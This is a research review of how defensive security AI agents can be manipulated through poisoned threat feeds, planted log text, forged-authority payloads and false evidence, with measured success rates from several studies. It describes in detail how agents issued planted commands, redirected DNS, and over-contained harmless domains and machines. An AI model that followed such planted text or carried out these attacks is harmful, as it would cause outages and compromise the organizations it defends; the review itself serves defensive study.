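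The low overlap also gives organizations a reason to buy more feeds. *You Can Tell a Cybercriminal by the Company they Keep* (2023) cites an average of 7.7 providers per defender. Each additional provider is another source an attacker could poison, and the attacker only needs to get past the most careless one.

Sharing platforms are a better target for attackers than any single vendor's feed, because several vendors take material from them. In Galloway and colleagues' study, five of nine antivirus vendors did this, though only one shared its own material. Galloway and colleagues warn that reports from several vendors may therefore not be independent. When an agent finds a domain on three lists, all three entries may come from the same upload.

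Free malware-detection rules also spread by copying. *Mining the YARA Ecosystem* (2026) counted over 8.4 million rules in 1,853 public repositories, and most of the rules were duplicates. Repositories that mirror others add new rules only after a delay, so a harmful rule might spread widely, but probably not all at once.

#### False reports written by machines

Researchers showed years ago that a language model can write convincing fake threat reports. Ranade and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small model by today's standards, on 1,000 security news articles, 16,000 vulnerability records and 500 technical reports. The model then continued real opening sentences with false details, such as attributing a Chinese espionage group to Russia. Cybersecurity professionals and threat hunters were as likely to accept the fakes as the genuine reports. The researchers also loaded fakes into a database of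 threats, which then gave wrong answers. They did not choose which errors the model wrote, so the study does not show that an attacker can use fakes to cause a chosen response.

In *AuthRank*, Jia, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) came closer to that. They wrote a blog post from a fictional security company claiming that a new domain was harmless, and added it to about 300 excerpts from threat reports and news. When they asked a model about the domain, it called the domain benign based on that post alone. A new domain has no history, so the fake post was the most relevant text available. When they used a ranking system that gives less weight to sources other documents don't support, the model answered that it didn't know. Jia and colleagues describe the test as illustrative, and acknowledge that their ranking also gives low scores to genuine first reports from unknown authors.

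The post was meant to hide an attack, but the same method might also make something harmless look dangerous. It would probably work better against a supplier's newly registered address, where a false claim might be all that an agent finds, than against a famous payment company that has already been written about extensively.

In other recent tests, too, no false report led an agent to isolate a machine or block an address. *ARBITRA* (2026) alters threat reports by adding false statements in an analyst's style, mixing in sentences from unrelated reports, or weakening the keywords, then measures whether models still assign the right attack techniques. *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025) leaves attackers out on purpose, arguing that models make enough mistakes on genuine reports. The idea that a false report could trigger such actions therefore remains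 a plausible extension of what researchers have measured.

### The routes compared

| Route | Who can write to it | What survives | Who reads it, and how soon | Cost to the attacker | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server logs | Anyone who can connect | Long text in web fields; at least 240 characters in a failed Windows login; up to 253 in a domain name | Each organization's agent, soon after an alert or perhaps never | One request per target | LevelBlue demonstrated it on test systems |
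| Mass email | Anyone with a mailing list | Most of the message, unless a filter removes it | Agents that check suspicious mail, within minutes to days | Very little per message | Plausible, not measured |
| Error-tracking and cloud-security platforms | Visitors to a customer's website, or anyone with its public key | Visitors' text in error messages; whole blocked requests on Cloudflare | Agents that customers connect, when someone asks for a review | One request or report per customer | Tenet demonstrated it on coding assistants, as Infosecurity Magazine reports |
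| Malware samples | Anyone who can upload a file | Web addresses; unclear for longer text | Vendors' sandboxes, often within five minutes; blocking takes an hour to ten days | One file | Galloway and colleagues measured it for web addresses only |
| Feeds and shared reports | Contributors; for open sources, anyone | Indicators, and descriptions if the receiving software keeps them | All subscribers, at their next reading | One convincing report | Jia and colleagues changed a verdict in a small test; no test of containment |

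### Many copies or one poisoned source

An attacker who uses logs, email or cloud platforms must deliver a separate copy of the text to each organization. This takes little effort, and nobody checks the text on behalf of all the targets. The attacker can also adapt each copy, for instance by naming software the target uses. But each copy has to get through a different combination of filters, log systems and searches, so the attacker would lose some targets at each stage.

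An attacker only has to get text into a feed or sample-sharing platform once, and subscribers then deliver it to their own agents. The subscribers receive nearly the same wording, from a source they chose to trust. But the attacker has to get past any checks the source makes and can't adapt the text to each reader. The source can also stop further readers from receiving the text by correcting it once, whereas no single owner could remove thousands of log entries.

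An attacker can combine the two methods. The attacker could plant a false claim in a report that connections from a certain address are a sign of a serious new attack, then easily create such connections at many organizations by scanning them. Each agent would find that its own logs matched the report, although the same attacker was behind both. This attack is hypothetical, but researchers have at least partly demonstrated each of the two routes it uses.

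### What makes the agents act at the same time

How far apart in time subscribers receive a new feed entry depends mainly on how often they check the feed. If they all check every T minutes, starting at unrelated times, the entry will have reached a fraction t/T of them after t minutes and all of them after T. If half check hourly and half check daily, all the hourly subscribers and one in 24 of the daily ones will have the entry after an hour, which is about 52% of the total. If the feed's owner removes the entry then, the other 48% never receive it.

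Real schedules could bring the readings closer together, because many automated jobs run exactly on the hour and a feed that sends new entries to its subscribers can reach them all within seconds. If a vendor takes three days to approve an entry, its customers all receive it three days late, but still together. If several vendors copy the entry from one another, their different delays mean that their customers receive it at different times. Galloway and colleagues' range of one hour to ten days is therefore a reason to doubt that one upload would cause simultaneous blocking across all vendors, though it could do so among the customers of one. They timed the vendors but did not measure how often customers' agents read the results, so the reading intervals in the example are only illustrative.

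Some software blocks every new indicator immediately, but an agent that investigates alerts may do nothing until something in its own telemetry matches it. If the false entry names a service that employees use all day, their ordinary traffic will produce a match within minutes. If it names something rarely used, the attacker can produce the match, for example by sending emails that link to the listed domain.

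The same applies to text in logs. A request that looks like a known attack is more likely to set off a detection rule, which makes an agent open the log entry and read the rest of the request. An attacker can plant a false report weeks in advance and send the triggering requests on a single afternoon. If the agents investigate their alerts promptly, they can read these separate copies closer together in time than they would read a feed that most subscribers check once a day.

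## Instructions hidden in the evidence

Text planted by an attacker does damage only if it changes the agent's verdict and that verdict leads to a command. Researchers have tested this sequence in several kinds of agent, though more often in those that repair faulty software than in those that respond to intruders.

### From a planted log entry to a command

Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues give the most detailed account in *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”* (2026). They attacked AIOps (AI for IT operations) agents, which respond to alerts about failing services by looking for the cause, then proposing a repair or carrying it out. One of their test systems was a small social network with an agent running on GPT-4o.

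The attack started with a program that listed the pages and forms a visitor could use. It then sent each of them malformed requests with the payload in one field after another, so the attacker didn't have to know in advance which fields the system would log. In one run, 120 requests left the payload in 29 telemetry records. In the main experiment, 100 requests left an average of about 75 such records on a social network, 22 on a hotel-booking site and fewer than six on an online shop.

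The failed requests also activated the agent, because the researchers had set an alert for more than 100 errors in a minute. The agent checked network errors, dropped packets and memory use, and its fifth query fetched the web server's log. One entry recorded a failed attempt to follow a nonexistent user. In place of a user name, it contained a claim that the web server was causing the errors because it didn't support current encryption, and advice to upgrade the server from a software source the attacker had chosen.

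The agent adopted the claim as its diagnosis and the advice as its remedy. It also looked up the server's version and put that in its report, although the payload hadn't mentioned the version. Details like this make a remedy look well researched to a person who has to approve it. A person or a second agent would then run the commands. Pasquini and colleagues counted an attack as successful once the agent had produced the attacker's remedy, so their success rates don't measure whether the commands would be run.

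A defensive agent follows the same sequence, but it looks for an intruder instead of a fault, and its remedy is usually containment. Pasquini and colleagues argue that their techniques would transfer to SOCs, but they left that for later work. *Architecting the Secure AI-SOC* (2026) presents a threat model with the same path for a SOC that uses Wazuh, a free SIEM. In this model, the planted text enters through a log field or the description of a threat-feed indicator, and the attack can end with unauthorized commands to the response tools.

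For a planted text to cause harm, the agent must start an investigation and read the text, the text must change the agent's verdict, and the verdict must lead to a harmful command. The chance of harm is the product of the chances of these four steps. With made-up values of 90%, 50%, 60% and 50%, it would be 13.5%. Published success rates usually cover only some of the steps, so a rate of 60% or 90% in an experiment can correspond to a much lower rate in practice.

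The steps also affect one another. In the Emerging Evaluations Project's tests of log assistants, the payload was meant to get an attacker's email address into the summary as the incident contact. With ten log entries, one of them planted, this worked in 60.4% of runs. With 50 entries, the planted one still reached the model every time, but the attack never worked. An agent investigating a single alert may well narrow its search to a handful of entries, and this payload worked best when there were few.

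### Overrides, forged authority and plausible repairs

The best-known payload is a blunt override, which orders the model to ignore its instructions and do something else. It worked poorly in two of these studies. Pandey and Bhujang put a payload into each of 120 malicious log entries and asked gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to label them. They tried four ways of presenting the logs and restricting the answer, and no override made the model label an attack benign in any of them. Pasquini and colleagues tried ten common overrides, three times each, on the set-up that had been easiest to attack, and all of them failed. The agent recognized the text as malicious in just over half of the runs and ignored it in most of the others.

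Forged authority works better. The attacker writes the payload as if it came from someone the model should defer to, such as the SOC's administrator, and states that the entry is already cleared. When Pandey and Bhujang gave the model the logs without any precautions, it labeled 68% of these attacks benign. The rate fell to 15% when they marked each field as untrusted data, but was 33% when they also forced the answer into a fixed format.

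A payload can also imitate the structure of the log by faking the marker that ends a log entry, then adding a verdict that appears to come from the logging software or an analyst. This changed only 17% of the labels but spoiled 96% of the summaries. A summary gives the model more ways to go wrong because the model has to choose which evidence to mention and how strongly to put it. The spoiled summaries usually left the attack out, played it down or concluded that nobody needed to act. They hardly ever explicitly labeled it benign, so software that checks the output only for the word "benign" would miss nearly all of them.

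Pandey and Bhujang tested 48 conditions, combining four kinds of payload, four ways of handling the logs and three tasks. The fourth kind of payload, made to look like encoded text, never worked. In the third task, the model had to recommend a response. Without precautions, forged authority made it advise against acting on 34% of the attacks, and imitated structure did so for 39%. Each condition included 120 attacks, so the larger differences are unlikely to be due to chance.

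All of these payloads pushed the model towards inaction. Pandey and Bhujang left the 80 harmless entries in each condition untouched, so they didn't measure how often the same tricks would make a harmless entry look dangerous. A forged administrator message could presumably order an isolation as easily as a clearance, but the model might not be equally likely to follow both.

The payload that Pasquini and colleagues used gives a plausible explanation for the problem that the agent is already investigating, then recommends a harmful fix that seems to follow from it. It doesn't need to override the agent's instructions or claim authority. The researchers call this technique adversarial reward-hacking. Reward hacking ordinarily means that an AI system meets its stated goal through a shortcut that its designers didn't intend. Here the attacker plants the shortcut, and the agent takes it while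 still working on its assigned task.

The researchers tested 36 combinations of three applications, two agent designs, two models and three harmful remedies, with five runs of each. The agents produced the attacker's remedy in 90% of the 180 runs. GPT-4.1 did so in 84% of its runs and the older GPT-4o in 96%. The rate was lowest for the hotel-booking site, at 82%, because an attacker could plant text there only in web addresses, where encoding garbled it. Another model judged whether the agent's remedy matched the attacker's. The researchers checked 20 of these judgements by hand and found no mistakes.

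In another test, the agent inspected the system on a schedule rather than in response to an alert. The attack still succeeded in 11 of 15 runs against the agent and model that had been hardest to mislead. So an attacker doesn't always need to trigger the investigation, though causing errors gives the agent something to find.

Filters that look for injected instructions mostly failed to detect these payloads, as they had with Shah's log entries. Microsoft's PromptShields and Meta's Prompt-Guard2 missed all of them, and DataSentinel, an academic detector, missed 85%. Pasquini and colleagues stopped every attack in their tests by removing visitors' text from the telemetry before the agent read it.

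The 90% figure may be too high for attacks on many SOCs at once, for two reasons. First, the attack program wrote a separate payload for each application and could include details such as the type of web server it ran. An attacker who plants one text in a shared feed can't tailor it to each target, so the method would probably work less often. Second, the study assumed that defenders had never considered the attack. A SOC's designers know that criminals write to their logs, so they are more likely to have warned the model about such attacks.

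On the other hand, this kind of payload may be well suited to triggering containment. Of the three remedies, downgrading a program to a version with a known flaw worked most often, at 93%. Pasquini and colleagues think this is because it looked most like an ordinary repair. Isolating a machine is the ordinary response to an intrusion, so a payload that described a plausible intrusion and recommended isolation would have the same advantage. Nobody tested this in the study.

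In Shah's tests on cloud logs, plausible text also worked better than obvious commands. GPT-4o resisted one blatant override in all five attempts. But when another log entry presented the planted command as the fix in a fictitious numbered company procedure, GPT-4o issued the command in all five attempts. Another model, Devstral 2, justified an injected command on the grounds that the logs documented the resolution.

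Override wording can still work when combined with other tricks. In *The Dark Side of Autonomy* (2026), a talk at the Black Hat Asia security conference, Nakajima attacked an agent that investigates compromised computers. The payload first closed the brackets of the data format that held the agent's evidence, so that the text after them seemed to be outside the evidence. That text was written as an order from a security administrator to disregard what the agent had found. Nakajima tested four models and four versions of the analyst's request. With one of the models, the attack worked every time for two of the versions.

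### Why the same attack can work always or never

Shah showed each of eight models 32 entries with planted commands, five times per entry. The models had tools for running commands and instructions to investigate production problems and fix them. The software intercepted the commands, so none ran.

| Model | Issued the exact planted command | Issued any dangerous command | Recognized the injection |
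|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 6.3% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 9.4% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 8.8% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 10.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 21.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 80.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 71.9% |

A model can recognize an injection and still do something dangerous. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never issued the planted command, but it issued a different dangerous command in 19.4% of the attack trials. It never did this in the 50 trials with harmless entries, so the planted text seems to have influenced it even when it didn't follow the instructions. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified a payload as suspicious and removed the web address that would have sent data to the attacker, but still issued the rest of the command, which changed a setting on a production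 system. An attacker who only wants an outage may not need the agent to follow the planted command exactly.

Some of the danger does not come from attackers. Llama issued dangerous commands in 44% of the trials with harmless entries, and Claude Opus 4.6 in 18%, slightly more than in the attack trials. Some of these entries were reports of resolved incidents, which Shah included to test whether a model would repeat repairs already made. An agent that treats every procedure it reads as a task is unsafe even when all its logs are genuine. When Shah told the models to report findings without carrying out fixes, seven of the eight almost never issued a planted command, but Llama still did in 30% of trials.

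The way an analyst words a request can matter as much as the model. Nakajima ran 800 trials with four models and four versions of a request to look for suspicious scheduled tasks, which are programs that Windows starts at set times. The attack succeeded if the agent hid the malicious task. When the request demanded an answer in a fixed, machine-readable format, the attack never worked on three models and worked in 12% of trials on the fourth. With the looser requests, it worked on qwen3-235B in 98% to 100% of trials. The attacker normally can't see the request, so the same payload could take over one organization's agent and fail at another that uses the same model.

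Claude Sonnet 4.6 issued none of the planted commands in Shah's 160 attack trials, but Tenet hijacked Claude Code, a coding agent, in nine out of ten attempts with an attack it calls Ghostjacking. SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections* (2026) reports that Claude Code was running Sonnet 4.6. The two tests used different payloads, tools and instructions, and any of these could explain the different results.

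According to SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad* (2026), Tenet also set one AI session to attack another and used each refusal to improve the wording until the target complied. Shah's fixed list of payloads didn't allow for this kind of revision. The article doesn't say whether the payload behind the nine-in-ten figure came from this process. But anyone who can rent the same model can use the method to practise privately before sending anything to a victim. A rate of 0% on a fixed list is therefore weak evidence of how a model would respond to a determined attacker.

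Success rates also go out of date quickly. Pandey and Bhujang built a simple simulator from earlier published results. It predicted that overrides would hide 92% of attacks when gpt-4o-mini labelled logs without precautions, but the real figure was zero. The newest models in the experiments described here were available by April 2026. Later models may resist these payloads better, but new payloads may also work where the old ones fail.

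### Attacks that reached a firewall or a domain

Nguyen provides the most direct evidence that text in logs can lead a security system to cause a denial of service on its own network, an attack Nguyen calls actuator hijacking. The target was a deployed detection-and-response system in which a language model reads logs and can change the firewall. The attacker had no access to the SOC and could only cause activity on a machine the SOC monitored. The undefended system carried out a harmful action in three of eight scenarios. In one, it blocked the network gateway, which connects the local network to the outside.

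Unlike most of the others, this experiment covers the whole chain from log to command. It is also very small, with one model and one deployment, as Nguyen acknowledges. A researcher chose the eight scenarios to cover different categories of attack, so they aren't a random sample of possible attacks. Even if they were, three successes would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 9% to 76%. Nguyen also withholds the payload details, which is responsible but makes the result harder for others to check. The study shows that a defensive agent can be made to cut off its own network, but it is weak evidence of how often this would happen elsewhere.

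Tenet's demonstration, presented at DEF CON on August 9, 2026, also ended in a real change to a system. The payload arrived in the browser-name field of a request that Cloudflare had blocked. It imitated a security scanner's report of a fault in a company's DNS records, which tell other computers where to find its website and mail servers. An agent in Cursor, another coding tool, had permission to read the blocked requests and change the records. To fix the supposed fault, it changed them so that web and email traffic could go to the attacker. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the agent also describes the issue as resolved.

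The attack resembles adversarial reward-hacking because it supplies both a fault and a fix. Tenet wanted to divert traffic, but a wrong DNS record can just as easily make a company's website and email unreachable. Setting a wrong DNS record is therefore one of the few demonstrated actions that could cause a serious outage.

Tenet sells protection against hijacked agents, so it has an interest in alarming results. Infosecurity Magazine, SC Media and SecurityWeek all repeat its nine-in-ten figure without giving the number of runs. SC Media also reports that Tenet found at least 48 organizations with a potentially susceptible set-up, including six confirmed Fortune 500 companies. This is a more useful measure of exposure than the share of large companies that use Cloudflare.

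Besides hiding evidence, Nakajima used planted text in one demonstration to make the agent report a legitimate task that updates the Edge browser, MicrosoftEdgeUpdateTaskMachineCore, as suspicious, with invented reasons. In other demonstrations, the agent followed a series of planted instructions and ran the attacker's program, which gave the attacker control of the machine or of another one connected to it. The agent was more likely to notice the attack when the planted text named the program directly than when the instruction was to open an ordinary-looking file.

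The false accusation against the Edge updater is closer to the concern here than anything in the 800 trials, because a great many Windows computers have that task. If agents at many organizations removed or blocked it, their browsers would stop receiving updates. But Nakajima gives no success rate for this attack, and the agent reported the task but did not remove it. The attacker also had to control a machine inside the organization already, and doing that at a thousand organizations would be much harder than sending each one a web request.

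*Poisoning the SOC* (Seymour, 2026), a DEF CON poster from the software company Salesforce, describes a test that follows planted text through a working SOC's log system. Such a test would help to connect these laboratory results. It catalogues which attacker-written fields survive in a production SIEM, then checks whether text in each field can steer the agents built on the SIEM. The poster lists decoy investigations and attacker-directed tool calls among the possible results, but its abstract gives no success rates.

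### The harmful actions that remain untested

Together, these studies show that a stranger's text can determine what an agent recommends, and sometimes what it does. They provide much less evidence about containment, because most of the researchers were trying to hide an intrusion or gain access.

| Harmful action | Evidence from planted text |
|---|---|
| Blocking the organization's own gateway | Nguyen: one scenario on a deployed system |
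| Changing where a domain points | Tenet: demonstrated on a coding agent, as SC Media reports |
| Adding an untrusted software source, downgrading a program or weakening a setting | Pasquini and colleagues: agents produced the remedy in 90% of runs |
| Changing access rights or running downloaded code | Shah: models issued the commands, which the software intercepted |
| Accusing a harmless, widely used program | Nakajima: demonstrated, no success rate |
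| Isolating a healthy machine, disabling a user's account, or deleting a needed file or email | No success rate in any of these studies |
| Blocking a supplier that many organizations use | No success rate in any of these studies |

The last two rows contain most of the actions needed to cause a mass outage. Addington's simulation gave an agent the tools for several of them, but its results don't separate planted instructions from false evidence. Promptfoo, which catalogues weaknesses in AI systems, lists an attack that makes agents isolate servers, block domains and reset accounts. The attack comes from OpenSec, a simulated test concerning agents that act on too little evidence.

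The missing rates may not resemble the published ones. A model may have learned to refuse a command that downloads and runs a program, since this is a common way to take over a computer. The same model might isolate a machine more readily, because isolation looks like a cautious, defensive step. But many agents have more tools for reading than for containment, and some products require a person's approval before they isolate anything. An experiment to measure these rates would have to give agents realistic permissions, plant text that accuses harmless machines, and count the containment commands the agents issue.

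Such an experiment would also have to count attacks that the agent recognizes. When Pasquini and colleagues' agent identified an override as malicious, it proposed countermeasures. They reasonably counted this as a failure for the attacker, but an attacker who wants to provoke containment could count it as a success. If the override arrives through a cloud service or mail provider that the organization depends on, an agent that correctly spots the attack may still treat the override as evidence of a threat and block the provider.

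## False evidence and agents that act too soon

An agent can do harm without obeying the attacker, for example by blocking a mail provider because an override instruction arrived through it. An attacker can aim for this from the start by planting false evidence against a harmless machine, account or domain and giving no instruction. Forged packets misled fixed rules in this way, and an agent that reasons well can make the same mistake if it starts from misleading evidence.

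### A payment company in a forged incident

Suppose an attacker wants many organizations to block the domain of a payment company their staff use every day. The attacker emails each organization a small program disguised as an invoice. The program does no damage, but it contacts the payment company's domain at regular intervals, as malware often does to get instructions from its operator. An employee reports the email, and a defensive agent investigates.

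The agent runs the attachment in a sandbox and sees the regular connections. It then searches the organization's telemetry and finds 400 other machines that contact the same domain. If a criminal controlled the domain, this would mean a serious outbreak, so the agent blocks the domain at the firewall. The domain's heavy ordinary use should have counted as evidence that it was legitimate, but the agent treats it as a reason to act urgently. The agent's mistake is to assume that whoever wrote the program also controls the domain it contacts. The email didn't tell anyone to block the domain, and the sandbox recorded the connections accurately.

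That assumption is usually reasonable. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that malware contacts its operator's domain in 90% of cases and any particular harmless domain in 1%. Seeing the connection then raises the odds that the domain is hostile by a factor of 90. But an attacker who wants to incriminate a harmless domain can make the malware contact it every time. If the agent has reason to suspect this, the connection is almost no evidence of who owns the domain.

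To expose the forgery, the agent needs evidence that the attacker could not have written. The organization's own connection records from before the email arrived would show that the accounting staff's browsers had contacted the domain for months, and other records would show that none of the 400 machines had run the attachment. Another threat-intelligence feed would be a worse check, because the attacker could have uploaded the same program to the feed's sources. The connection records would help less if the organization had only just started using the payment company.

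*Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026), a paper on automated investigation of cloud intrusions, recommends separating the fields that a cloud provider fills in from those that a client supplies, such as file names and browser names. Otherwise, it warns, an analyst could trust fabricated indicators because the system's other findings are sound. Separating the fields would stop an invented file name from passing as the provider's own record, but it would not resolve the payment example, because the sandbox itself recorded a real connection.

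Agents may also fail to look for the evidence that would clear the domain. *SecRespond* (2026) tested 23 models on compromised cloud machines and found that they reliably discovered the problems an alert pointed to, but struggled to investigate beyond it. In the payment example, the false evidence comes with the alert, but the agent has to look for the evidence against it. *APTInvestBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) had eleven models investigate reconstructed intrusions. On average, the models gathered enough evidence for 44.3% of the attack actions they could have found in the logs, and their formal citations supported only 25.0%. Both studies concern evidence of real attacks, so they don't measure how often an agent would find evidence that a suspect is harmless.

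Correct evidence doesn't help if it can't change what the agents do. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) describes a simulated incident in which the lead agent contained the wrong one of two network gateways. Another agent identified the compromised gateway and objected, but the lead refused to change the target. The final record still listed the wrong gateway as contained. This is a single case, and it involved no forged evidence.

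### Why filters for injected commands miss it

*Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026), a study of detectors that read a model's internal activity, defines an injection as an instruction for the agent to do something its user didn't request. The fake invoice contains no such instruction, so a detector that looks for them can't be expected to flag it.

*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) reports the closest test of such detectors, which used 4,200 pairs of business emails. The emails in each pair differed only in one clause, which either claimed that some authority had already approved a reply from the recipient's email assistant or made an ordinary request without that claim. Two of Meta's detectors, Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the versions apart, where 1 is perfect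 and 0.5 is chance.

The detectors failed because they were given only the message, and whether a claim is true depends on facts outside it. The same problem applies to false evidence in a SOC, though the scores may not be exactly the same, since false evidence suggests guilt and these emails claimed permission.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue, informally, that no fixed policy can stop every such attack without also blocking legitimate requests. An attacker can always make up a claim that, if true, would justify the desired action, and an agent that rejects all such claims will also reject the true ones. This argument holds only if the agent can't verify the claim when it decides. An assistant reading a stranger's email often can't, but a SOC's agent can search months of logs. The argument is therefore strong against filters that inspect only the text, but weaker against an agent that compares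 the text with records the attacker couldn't change.

Making a filter stricter causes other problems. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) retested detectors on the output of agents' tools. At their default settings, some caught many injections but also raised false alarms on a fifth of the harmless outputs. When these detectors were adjusted to keep false alarms at 1%, they missed almost every injection. Dai (2026), in *StateFence*, describes another problem in a SOC, where the same string can be an attack on an agent that summarizes an incident and essential evidence for an agent that extracts indicators from it.

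Two more studies found that plausible stories worked where commands failed, though both tried to make something malicious look harmless. *ALIBI* (2026) planted text in 35 programs that a model had correctly identified as malicious. A cover story that gave the program a legitimate purpose changed 30 of the verdicts, while explicit override commands changed none.

Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, let an attacking model revise its text after seeing only the verdict. In one story that worked, the site's engineers had authorized a debugging tool for an urgent repair. Gemini 3.1 flash-lite, a small Google model, dismissed 19 of 46 attacks without any planted text, and the attacker got it to dismiss 56% of the rest within eight attempts. Gemini 4 was harder to fool, and the attacker's success rate was 17% after one attempt and did not rise with three more.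 Neither study tested a story that incriminates something harmless, which might work better or worse.

### OpenSec: agents that can contain the wrong target

Researchers had already provoked false alarms in other language-model systems. In *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024) attacked safeguards, which reject unsafe requests to a chatbot. They used the internal parameters of Llama Guard 3 to find strings of about 30 characters that made it reject over 97% of harmless requests. The attacker had to get the string into the victim's own prompt template, for instance by tampering with a configuration file, which requires more access than writing to a SOC's logs.

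*OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) tested security agents that could contain attacks themselves. Each episode simulates an intrusion in which the attacker sends a phishing email, uses a stolen login, moves to another machine, reaches some data and tries to copy it out. A language model plays the attacker, but the simulator allows only moves that fit the current stage. The agent has 15 steps, during which the attack continues unless the agent contains it. It can search logs, open emails and alerts, isolate a machine, block a domain, reset a user's account and submit a report. Every scenario includes planted text meant to steer the agent. Each piece of evidence is labeled as untrusted, corroborated or verified.

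The false-positive rate in OpenSec is the share of episodes in which the agent takes at least one wrong containment action. The rate is easy to misread because every episode includes a real attack. An episode counts as a false positive even if the agent stops the intruder but also blocks one harmless domain. The evidence-gated action rate is the share of containment actions taken after the agent fetches trusted evidence about the target. If the agent isolates the right machine without looking it up first, that action does not count as evidence-gated.

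Barnes's paper covers the first four models in the table. His blog post *frontier security agents lack restraint* (2026) adds the other four. Each model was tested in 40 episodes. The column for wrong containment "when it acted" is calculated from the two columns before it.

| Model | Episodes with any containment | Episodes with a wrong containment (false-positive rate) | Wrong containment when it acted | Actions after checking trusted evidence | Contextualized injection succeeded |
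|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 82.5% | 37.5% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45% | 72% | 39.2% | 20% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 75% | 57.5% | 77% | 42.9% | 15% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 92.5% | 65% | 70% | 54.2% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 97.5% | 97.5% | 62.6% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 92.5% | 92.5% | 72.2% | 42.5% |
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 97.5% | 60% | 62% | 35.2% | 15% |
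| Kimi K2.5 | 52.5% | 45% | 86% | 26.7% | 25% |

GPT-5.2 took its first containment action at step 4 on average, and Sonnet 4.5 at step 10 or 11. Sonnet 4.5 took a wrong action in 45% of its 40 episodes, a far lower rate than GPT-5.2's, mostly because it contained nothing in 15 of them. In the 25 episodes where it did act, it took a wrong action 72% of the time.

Barnes reports that every model identified the real threat when it acted, but that the four models in the paper also took roughly two wrong containment actions for every five correct ones. GPT-5.2 repeatedly blocked harmless billing and personnel sites. Barnes attributes this to the model learning in training to expect attackers to go after such services. If he is right, an attacker might find it easier to incriminate a payment company than a less obvious target.

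Sonnet 4.6 took a wrong action in 92.5% of episodes, even though it looked up trusted evidence before 72.2% of its containment actions, the highest rate of any model. This measure, the evidence-gated action rate, only records whether the agent fetched evidence about the target, so an agent can score well and still misread what it found.

#### Over-reaction and obedience

Barnes separately measures how often agents obey planted text. A violation occurs when the agent has seen a payload and then uses something from it in a command, such as a domain that appeared nowhere else. Crude overrides rarely worked. Contextualized payloads, such as fake security advisories and forged log entries, succeeded in 15% to 25% of episodes for the four models in the paper. More complicated payloads, some multilingual, succeeded in at most 10% of episodes.

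At these rates, at most 13 of GPT-5.2's 40 episodes had a violation, while 33 had a wrong containment. So in at least 20 episodes, it contained something harmless without any violation that the test could detect. An attacker may only need to start an investigation for such an agent to over-react, though the attacker has little control over what the agent harms.

If an agent blocks a domain that only a fake advisory mentioned, it may have followed an instruction or accepted the advisory as evidence, and Barnes counts both as the same violation. The contextualized rate is therefore the nearest available measurement of how well false evidence works, but it includes attacks by instruction. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did worst here, although they issued the fewest planted commands in Shah's cloud-log tests. This may be because a model that refuses a stranger's commands can still believe a stranger's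 security warning.

#### How far to trust the numbers

Promptfoo says the payloads trick agents into indiscriminate containment, a stronger claim than the experiment supports. Barnes ran no episodes without planted text, so he can't say how many of the wrong actions the attacker caused. Promptfoo also notes that its catalogue documents no independent reproduction.

With 40 episodes, GPT-5.2's 82.5% is compatible with a true rate between about 68% and 91%, and Sonnet 4.5's 45% with one between 31% and 60%. The uncertainty may be greater, because the paper reports 40 episodes but lists only 20 evaluation scenarios of the difficulty it used, and doesn't explain the mismatch.

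The set-up may also have encouraged the models to act hastily. The agent's prompt listed every containment tool with examples of how to use it. According to the project's leaderboard (OpenSec, 2026), responses were limited to 600 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.5 ran without the extended reasoning that Kimi K2.5 used by default. All eight models were available by February 2026, and later models may behave differently.

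An agent gains a point for each correct containment and loses half a point for each wrong one, up to a limit, but the scoring does not penalize missed attacks. Barnes chose this scoring to focus on wrong actions, and warns that the total score is not enough to decide whether to deploy an agent. An agent that never contained anything would have a false-positive rate of zero. Of the paper's four models, Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest false-positive rate and also the lowest total score.

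### Ordinary false alarms and human analysts

The nearest comparison with people suggests that agents are about as prone to ordinary false alarms as analysts are. *SIR-Bench* (Begimher, Leo and colleagues, 2026) tested an Amazon Web Services agent on 794 simulated cloud incidents. The agent detected 97.1% of the real attacks and correctly dismissed 73.4% of the false alarms, though the paper's results by incident type imply about 69%. In the records of working SOCs, experienced analysts typically detect 85% to 90% and dismiss 70% to 80%, but they didn't see the same cases. The agent did worst on harmless files that looked malicious, dismissing fewer than half of those alarms. It gave verdicts but took no action on them, and nobody was trying to fool it.

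Begimher and colleagues weight detection nine times as heavily as the dismissal of false alarms, because a missed attack can lead to stolen data while a false alarm wastes an analyst's time. The agent prompt in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) contains a similar rule that missing an attack is substantially worse than passing a harmless event to an analyst. Both choices make sense when the agent's verdict only leads to human review. If an agent can isolate machines, the same rule makes it more likely to accept weak evidence, and a false alarm causes an outage.

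### What waiting costs

An agent that waits for certainty gives a real intruder more time. In Canale's simulated company, automatic containment stopped 17 attacks at a median of 8.9 minutes, with six human reviews a day. Human review of every alert stopped 32 attacks, but at a median of 28.7 minutes and with 76 reviews a day. Two of the 16 automatic actions a day hit something harmless that resembled an attack.

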